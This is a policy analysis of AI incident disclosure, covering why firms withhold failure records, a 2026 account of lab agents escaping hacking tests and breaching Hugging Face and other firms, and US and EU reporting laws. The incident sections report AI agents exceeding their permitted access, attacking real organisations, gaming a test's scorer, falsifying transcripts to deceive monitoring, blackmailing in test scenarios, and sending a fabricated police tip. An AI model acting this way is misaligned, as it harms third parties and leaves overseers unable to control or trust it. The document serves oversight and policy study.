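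### Why neither company shares first

Suppose two companies can each share their failure records or keep them private. Say, with invented numbers, that a company that shares loses 3 points, through lost advantage and bad publicity, and the company that receives the records gains 5.

| | B shares | B keeps its records |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 3, B gains 5 |
| A keeps its records | A gains 5, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

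Both companies would be better off if both shared. But whatever B does, A gets 3 more by keeping its records private, and the same is true for B, so neither shares. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reducing the loss from sharing doesn't solve it unless the loss disappears entirely. If a company lost only 1 by sharing, each would gain 4 when both shared, but would still do better by taking the other's records and giving nothing back.

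Repeated exchange can help. Suppose each company stops sharing for good once the other withholds. If continued sharing earns 2 per round, while withholding earns 5 once and nothing afterwards, sharing is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 60%. But withholding is hard to detect. As in Dye's problem, a company that receives no records from its partner can't tell whether the partner is hiding failures or has had none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading AI developers have agreed to share some safety information, faces the same difficulty.

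Sharing is even harder when companies have unequal amounts of data. If A has a huge fleet and B has a small one, B's records might be worth only 1 to A. Mutual sharing would then leave A worse off by 2, so A would refuse even if B promised to share in return.

A government could change the outcome by fining companies more than 3 for withholding records, but the result depends partly on what the rule covers. Franke and Simons (2023) modelled an imperfectly enforced law that compels only low-value firms to disclose. In their model, low-value firms disclosed because the law required it, high-value firms disclosed voluntarily, and those in the middle stayed silent. Similarly, under an AI law that covers only serious harm, companies might report disasters and advertise successes but not disclose near misses.

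A duty to disclose can also discourage companies from looking for problems. In a model from Kellogg School of Management lecture notes, a seller that knows its quality must disclose it. Good news raises the price and bad news lowers it, but these effects cancel out on average, so the seller gains nothing by finding out. If testing costs anything, the seller won't test. An AI company would have other reasons to test, such as making a product that works, but a reporting law would still be safer if it also required testing and monitoring.

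### The penalty on candour

A company that publishes its failures gives journalists, critics and regulators something specific to examine. Its silent competitors may have had the same failures, but nobody can write a detailed story about them.

When Anthropic disclosed blackmail by Claude in 2025, for example, news coverage concentrated on Claude. Some readers also mistook a related behaviour, reporting users to the authorities, for an intended feature, although the system card had described it as concerning. A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The problem was common to the industry, but the first company to report it got most of the attention. This doesn't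 seem to have hurt Anthropic much commercially, as its revenue kept growing quickly.

Self-driving companies have faced a similar imbalance. While Tesla was still redacting its robotaxi crash narratives, reporters could describe how its competitors' cars had crashed but had much less to write about Tesla's crashes.

Looking harder for failures also carries a penalty, and medicine has better evidence of this. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria et al., 2013) compared US hospitals by how often they scanned surgical patients for blood clots. After adjustment for differences between patients, the quarter of hospitals that scanned least reported 5.0 clots per 1,000 patients, and the quarter that scanned most reported 13.5. Some of the gap may reflect sicker patients whom the adjustment missed. But hospitals that scan more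 will find more clots, so a public ranking based on these rates would make careful hospitals look dangerous. An AI company that improves its monitoring could also look more dangerous if outsiders only count its reported incidents.

### Whether candour earns trust

Openness can improve trust when people already know that something has gone wrong. Mazor and colleagues asked members of a US health plan to imagine that a doctor had made a mistake in their care (*Health Plan Members' Views about Disclosure of Medical Errors*, 2004). Those who read a version in which the doctor fully explained the error and took responsibility reported more trust and were less likely to say they would change doctors. The effect on whether they would seek legal advice was less consistent. The errors were imagined, and patients have a personal relationship with their doctor that few people have with an AI company.

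In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), Amir, Levi and Livne compared cyber-attacks that companies voluntarily disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% after voluntary disclosure and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered.

This difference is weaker evidence for honesty than it looks, because companies seem to have withheld the more severe attacks, so part of it reflects the damage and not the secrecy. The comparison also leaves out attacks that nobody discovered, which did no harm to the company's reputation. Even if secrecy explained the whole difference, a company that cared only about its share price would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of discovery was below about 19% (0.7 divided by 3.6). The chance that outsiders will discover a near miss inside an AI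 company will often be lower than that.

A company has more reason to disclose bad news if it expects to benefit from a reputation for honesty over many years. Smith cites a model by Beyer and Dye in which managers disclose bad news partly to seem forthcoming. According to Jiang, a firm is also more likely to release bad news after other companies in its industry do, because investors become more suspicious of silence. One AI company's admission could therefore prompt its rivals to disclose, provided that customers and regulators start asking whether they have had the same problem.

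## What AI labs disclosed about their own incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases and soon found three. The UK government's AI testers, Meta and Google later disclosed incidents too, and Anthropic disclosed more. Most of these incidents happened during tests of what a model could do, often with its usual safeguards off.

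### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had told law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) explained that the attackers were its own agents. The agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were taking an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They had got out of the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when.

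A technical report on 26 August gave the dates. According to OpenAI, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the compromise, but the alert was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff connected the two on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. The July statement was therefore accurate but flattering. These dates fit a Reuters report, relayed in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, that OpenAI knew nothing of the compromise until Hugging Face's post.

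OpenAI also admitted to missing earlier warnings. In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline and closed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

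OpenAI had records of these near misses, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not realized that the agents were working together.

OpenAI also let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had described the agents as looking for the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

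### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July, a day after it started looking. The earliest dated from April. After finding a fourth case in August, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

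That is partly reassuring, but a model can misjudge another model's transcripts. METR also used a model to read transcripts, and found that it often uncritically adopted the reviewed agent's point of view.

Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. At first, it called the incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, playing down evidence that the targets were real. When Anthropic replayed one incident and made the evidence clearer, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

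In its September summary, Anthropic also states that one model deleted records while attacking a real company. Its July post had mentioned that the model gained access to several hundred rows of data, but not that it deleted anything. Anthropic blames its overconfident first explanation partly on its wish to disclose quickly. Quick disclosure was still worthwhile, but anyone who read only the first post would have thought the incident less serious than it was.

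### The UK test, Meta and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an incident report on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. This is one of the few rates for a single test that an outsider can calculate from these disclosures. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time.

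According to CNN (2026), Anthropic first stressed the "deliberately permissive conditions" of the test and the lack of evidence that the model had escaped from a secure environment. In October, it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from UK AISI. *An alignment assessment* called the behaviour concerning and examined what it revealed about the model's alignment.

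Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN covered the Meta case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The Indian Express reported in September that Google's model had entered three companies' systems (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### Visa applications and a police tip

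In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious incidents. The company's models had run commands on outside servers, got around restrictions on paid data and submitted forms on real websites.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department did not process any of them.

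In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, it reached a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police a tip. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The tip was flagged as spam, so nobody investigated it.

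Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its AI model had sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police in early October, and that they criticised the company for taking two months to report it.

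### Where the time went

| Incident (2026) | Happened | Detected | Affected party told | Public told | Found by | Investigated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 16 July; OpenAI: 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Both companies, outside security firms, METR and Redwood |
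| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was hard to reach | 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic and its testing partner; METR from September |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic | Anthropic; METR from September |
| UK AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 | July | By 4 August | Unclear | 4 August | UK AISI | UK AISI and Anthropic |
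| Meta test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google test | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August | Unclear | By October | October | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, police tip | 18 July | 28 September | Early October | 9 October | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic took far longer to notice its incidents than to disclose them. The police tip went unnoticed in its logs for 72 days, and Anthropic disclosed it 11 days after finding it. Anthropic took at least 12 weeks to detect the April case and another six days to disclose it. The January case went unnoticed for at least six months. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have done little to shorten these delays, but continuous monitoring would have helped much more.

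### What researchers asked about the Hugging Face breach

The first statements left out much of what outsiders needed to judge how worrying the breach was. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that US state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. It also lists the questions that remained open in July, including some posed by the researcher Stephen Casper. The table shows what OpenAI had published on five of these questions by the end of July and by 26 August, and whether METR's investigation covered them.

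| Question | OpenAI in July | OpenAI on 26 August | Did METR examine it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How secure was the test environment? | "Highly isolated", but with a previously unknown flaw | Agents had taken over the same service days earlier, and until then many test runs had shared one login | No |
| What prompts and incentives did the models have? | The test prompted them to attempt advanced attacks | Many tasks may have been impossible, and training had sometimes rewarded cheating | Prompts yes, training no |
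| How did their safeguards differ from those of public models? | Fewer refusals and no filters on hacking | Adding the normal product instructions and tools could cut such behaviour more than 100-fold | Only in part |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Models had used a few outside accounts in other tests | Warning signs in May, June and early July | Only from 26 June |
| How long did detection take? | No date given | Six to eight days after the breach | No |

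OpenAI answered most of these questions in its August report, five weeks after its first statement. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. This finding about incentives is especially useful because it suggests a practical fix for other developers, which is to check for impossible tasks before giving a test to a persistent agent. The agents' training also mattered. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the training runs behind the unreleased model.

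The answers about safeguards and detection are weaker because they rest only on OpenAI's statements. OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's investigation and its planned fixes. The 100-fold reduction, for example, comes from tests that OpenAI ran after the incident.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general terms of the arrangement. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. OpenAI also removed some context about how the unreleased model had been trained and used. METR states that, except where it notes otherwise, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. But the missing context about training would help other developers judge whether their own models might do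 the same.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It gives METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the incident period, and it allows employees to share confidential information.

### Why system cards missed these incidents

Before 2026, developers disclosed bad behavior by their models mainly in system cards. A system card is published when the model is released, so it can't cover anything the developer hasn't noticed by then. The models in Anthropic's four cases were taking hacking tests of the kind Anthropic regularly runs before a release, but Anthropic had already released three of the models when it found out what they had done.

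Developers never publish system cards for some models. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that drove the Hugging Face breach, and one of Anthropic's incidents involved an internal research model. A developer may test such models with fewer safeguards than its products have, so leaving them out removes some of the riskiest activity from the record.

Anthropic had already reported in system cards that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business and that Claude Mythos Preview searched recklessly for user credentials. It regards the 2026 incidents as more severe versions of the same behaviour, but acknowledges that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

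Anthropic now publishes reports on model behaviour between releases, in addition to its system cards and the risk reports it issues every three to six months. It has promised clear criteria for what it will report and when. With those criteria, outsiders could tell whether a month without a report meant nothing had happened or Anthropic had decided not to publish.

### Safety reasons for withholding part of a record

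Companies sometimes have good safety reasons to hold information back, but each reason covers only part of a record.

The clearest case for withholding details is an unpatched flaw, because attackers can use it if a developer describes it before the owner has fixed it. Anthropic cited this risk, along with the organisations' own requests, as a reason for not naming them in its October report. This risk justifies withholding the flaw and the owner's name until the fix is made, but not the date, the model's instructions or its reasoning. The name may come out anyway. Anthropic wrote only of "a police department", but Philadelphia's police spoke publicly about the tip on the same day.

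A full transcript of a successful attack could also teach someone else to repeat it. A company can address this risk by replacing the working commands and code with a plain description of what the model was trying to do at each step. The risk is a weaker reason to withhold a transcript when the model used well-known techniques, as in Anthropic's first three cases. Anthropic has since released the one transcript it promised in July, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository.

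Investigators often need to examine the dangerous material itself. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the attack data, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI until the company turned them off. Giving vetted researchers restricted access is therefore better than deleting the material or keeping it from everyone.

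User privacy explains little of what companies withheld in 2026, because most of the incidents happened in tests that involved no customer data. Data that models took from other organisations is the more relevant privacy concern, but a developer can usually remove it without making the record useless. For instance, when Anthropic quoted the false police tip, it replaced the street name with a description and left the rest readable.

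The last reason is test contamination. Developers train models partly on text from the internet. If that text includes a transcript of a test, a later model may know the answer, or may behave well only because it recognises the test. A related problem occurred in the Hugging Face breach, where agents used the published paper about ExploitGym to guess its scoring method. They wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, and many then researched ways to tamper with those transcripts. METR found small-scale falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

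Contamination is a reason to protect a test's questions, answers and scoring rules, and sometimes whole transcripts. Developers can also put a unique string in a published transcript so that others can filter it out of their training data, but this only works if everyone does so. Anthropic has added a test resembling its own incidents to its pre-release checks, so future models may have read about the situation the test puts them in.

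None of these reasons justifies hiding the date of an incident, how long it took to detect, how many runs it involved or which safeguards were on. Those facts would let outsiders compare companies, and a company could publish them within days.

### Whether outsiders would have found out anyway

A cynical reading is that these companies admitted only what others were about to reveal. The Hugging Face breach fits this reading. By the time OpenAI spoke, Hugging Face had announced the attack and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI's involvement would probably have come out anyway. The UK AISI, not Anthropic, was the first to publish the incident in its own test.

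OpenAI was also under pressure when it published its fuller account in August. Fortune (2026) reported in July that security researchers and executives were pushing the company to publish more. Even so, OpenAI volunteered that it had missed warnings in May and June, which outsiders would have struggled to discover.

Anthropic's cases are much harder to explain as forced admissions. The first two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, and the police had a tip in their spam folder. Voluntary disclosure worked in these cases, because the incidents would probably have stayed hidden if Anthropic had kept quiet.

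Anthropic searched its logs only after OpenAI's admission, by which time some of the evidence had been there for months. Once it had told the affected organisations, any of them could have gone public, so it had less to lose by publishing. Its most important voluntary decisions were to search its logs and to tell those organisations.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers. A company that found an incident and kept it secret, or never searched for one, would not be among those disclosing. In the table above, every case that a developer clearly found first comes from Anthropic. Its models may cause more incidents than its rivals' do, or it may look harder and publish more. Other companies could help settle this by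 publishing how many transcripts they searched, how they searched them and how many incidents of each severity they found, even if they found none.

Voluntary investigations also depend on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this worry affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

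## What the law requires AI developers to report

AI companies often delay disclosing incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

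No general US law required either company to act faster. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that federal law covers AI incidents only when they fall under older rules. For example, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Every state also requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A model that behaves alarmingly in a test may not trigger any of these rules.

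In July 2025, China and the European Union were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports about general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. Three US states have since passed their own laws.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police |
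| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "Serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
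| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | December 2027 or August 2028 | "Serious incident" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities |

The fines vary more than the deadlines. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law sets no fine for them if they don't. New York allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the EU maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

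The laws also cover few developers. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it encourages but does not require reports about smaller models. The EU presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category at a tenth of that threshold, 10^25 operations. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that relying on these thresholds misses important dangers. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. Under the state laws, a developer of models like these would probably not have to report anything, so they want independent incident reporting as well.

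### Whether the Hugging Face breach was a "critical safety incident"

The three state laws share a four-part definition of a critical safety incident, and an event qualifies if it meets any one part. In July, after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the breach.

| Part of the definition | Did the breach meet it? |
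|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), causing death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, because the breach injured nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

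The second part is especially hard to meet, because a catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The news would cover an event that large long before anyone filed a report.

Only the fourth part could apply without any harm, and it requires several conditions, the first of which is deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by cheating on its test, but might equally have been using every available means to solve the task. The evidence of deception became stronger when METR found that agents had researched tampering with their transcripts and had falsified some entries, which looks more like an attempt to deceive whoever was monitoring them.

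The second condition is that the behaviour occurred outside a test designed to elicit it. The agents were taking a hacking test, but OpenAI had designed it to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, so Arnold and Llerena see only a distant connection to mass casualties. However, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, as well as models that evade their developer's control. The agents did both, on a small scale. Under the law, an incident must *demonstrate* increased risk, and hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack could reasonably count as doing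 so.

According to GovAI, California officials disagreed and said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

A company can easily decide that it has nothing to report when several uncertain conditions must all be met. If a lawyer thinks each of three independent conditions has a 60% chance of being met, the chance that all three are met is about 22%. Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company often can't tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an incident shows increased risk, until someone has investigated. The duty to report therefore depends on the findings of an investigation that the report itself might have prompted.

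### What OpenAI told the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, but its definition still depends on harm. It covers only cases where an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act has separate reporting duties for models and for the systems built from them. The duty for systems, in Article 73, will apply to high-risk ones, such as AI used in recruitment or medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists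 early warning of harmful patterns among the purposes of these reports. Because the duty begins only after harm, it is poorly suited to giving early warning, at least to the first people harmed.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a template for these reports and specifies in it that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

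OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that OpenAI had to report the breach, which caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and arguably no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

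The Act may not cover some future cases, partly because it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI had released only one of the two models involved in the breach. If a similar attack involved only unreleased models, the developer would have a stronger argument that the Act did not apply.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. It tells developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, within five days. A final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident, should explain the root cause and include any related patterns found in monitoring, such as data on near misses. A signatory that followed the code would give the AI Office much of what a researcher would want. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description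 and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI published more than that on its website within a day of connecting its agents to the breach.

### The federal guidance and the White House's demand

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that describes incidents like these much better than the state laws do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI.

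NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or ensure human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the agent as instructed, so they don't class the event as primarily a control incident. The definition covers unauthorised payments and messages as well as hacking. It also covers an agent moving physical machinery without permission, which could include a robot.

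A control near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. This might include a case where an agent found a stolen password and planned to use it but ran out of time.

The Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident under this definition. Some of the warning signs that OpenAI missed beforehand probably are too. Its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in May, and the definition doesn't require an agent to attack anybody. Hoefer makes a similar point about the model that submitted practice visa applications to the real State Department website. The model had crossed a limit, even though nobody had hacked it and it had not hacked the department. The NSA's own press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions with "real-world impacts", so a company that relied on it might wrongly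 leave out an escape that stayed inside the company's network.

The guidance sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- Prepare: design technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and are secure.
- Respond: collect and keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
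- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly.

Several of the detailed recommendations would have addressed weaknesses in OpenAI's tests. The agencies advise developers to restrict agents' network access to an approved list where possible, and to stop agents from communicating outside intended channels, which OpenAI's agents had done through a shared software service. The advice on restarting also applies, since agents reached the internet again a day after OpenAI resumed its tests. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance is aimed especially at unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which the state and EU laws cover poorly.

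None of this is compulsory. A week before the guidance came out, however, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force demanded that AI companies immediately disclose incidents and remedy any harm. The demand came after Anthropic reported the visa applications, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, as *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) points out. It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Without a statute behind it, the demand is best understood as political pressure, which can still work on companies that want government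 contracts or fear stricter laws.

In mid-October, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. He was still discussing protocols with companies when the task force met on 12 November. On 2 November, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on its May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The report lists sharing incident information as an area for future work. So companies know whom to tell, but the basic terms, including what stays confidential, remain unsettled.

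Reports of the November meeting also differ on who would receive more protection. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, from a software company's news page, the task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a discussion about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks on them. These organizations would be reporting as victims of AI misuse rather than as developers of models that failed. Even if Emergent's account is correct, advice to federal agencies wouldn't bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits.

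EconoTimes notes that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is close to expiring. That law protects companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, partly by exempting what they share from public-records requests. It could cover some details of an AI agent's intrusion, but it is much less certain to cover an account of why the agent misbehaved.

### Who can read a report after a company files it

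California's Office of Emergency Services reviews each developer's report. The office or the attorney general may share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. SB 53 doesn't list researchers among the recipients, and they can't get the reports through a public-records request because the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. This exemption is a stronger barrier than the one around Tesla's crash narratives, because Tesla had to claim confidentiality for the material it wanted to hide.

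From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Aggregation works well for thousands of hospital errors, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and few if any of their incidents meet the definition, so officials may have nothing to summarise. If California receives two reports in a year, officials could hardly describe either in useful detail without revealing which company it came from.

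New York's office will also publish annual reports. The state's general public-records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially harm a company's competitive position. In Illinois, information can also remain inside the government. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of how they use their models internally, and warn that important findings could be "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Those assessments could reveal deceptive behaviour that doesn't amount to a reportable incident.

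California's law also lets the state accept an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of its own. If Michael's process became that scheme, the reports might go to national security agencies instead of state officials. The Freedom of Information Act would apply to the reports, but agencies could withhold confidential business information and classify some of the rest.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. EU rules on access to documents also let the Commission refuse a request that would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Outside experts have limited access through the Act's scientific panel of independent specialists, who can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer and can alert the AI Office to risks. But they work under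 confidentiality rules, so they couldn't publish a dataset of what they saw. Article 78 also allows the EU to share confidential information with regulators in countries that have suitable agreements, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that the US could learn about its own companies this way.

No reporting law in the table gives ordinary safety researchers the right to see the reports. These laws may help governments learn more about AI failures, but on their own they will do little to help outside research.

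### Whether reporting near misses should be mandatory

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, wants governments to change much of this. In September 2026, it made seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent was responsible.
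5. Specify what data developers must keep.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Most of these respond to problems in the Hugging Face case. For example, when Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded some important subjects from the outside investigation.

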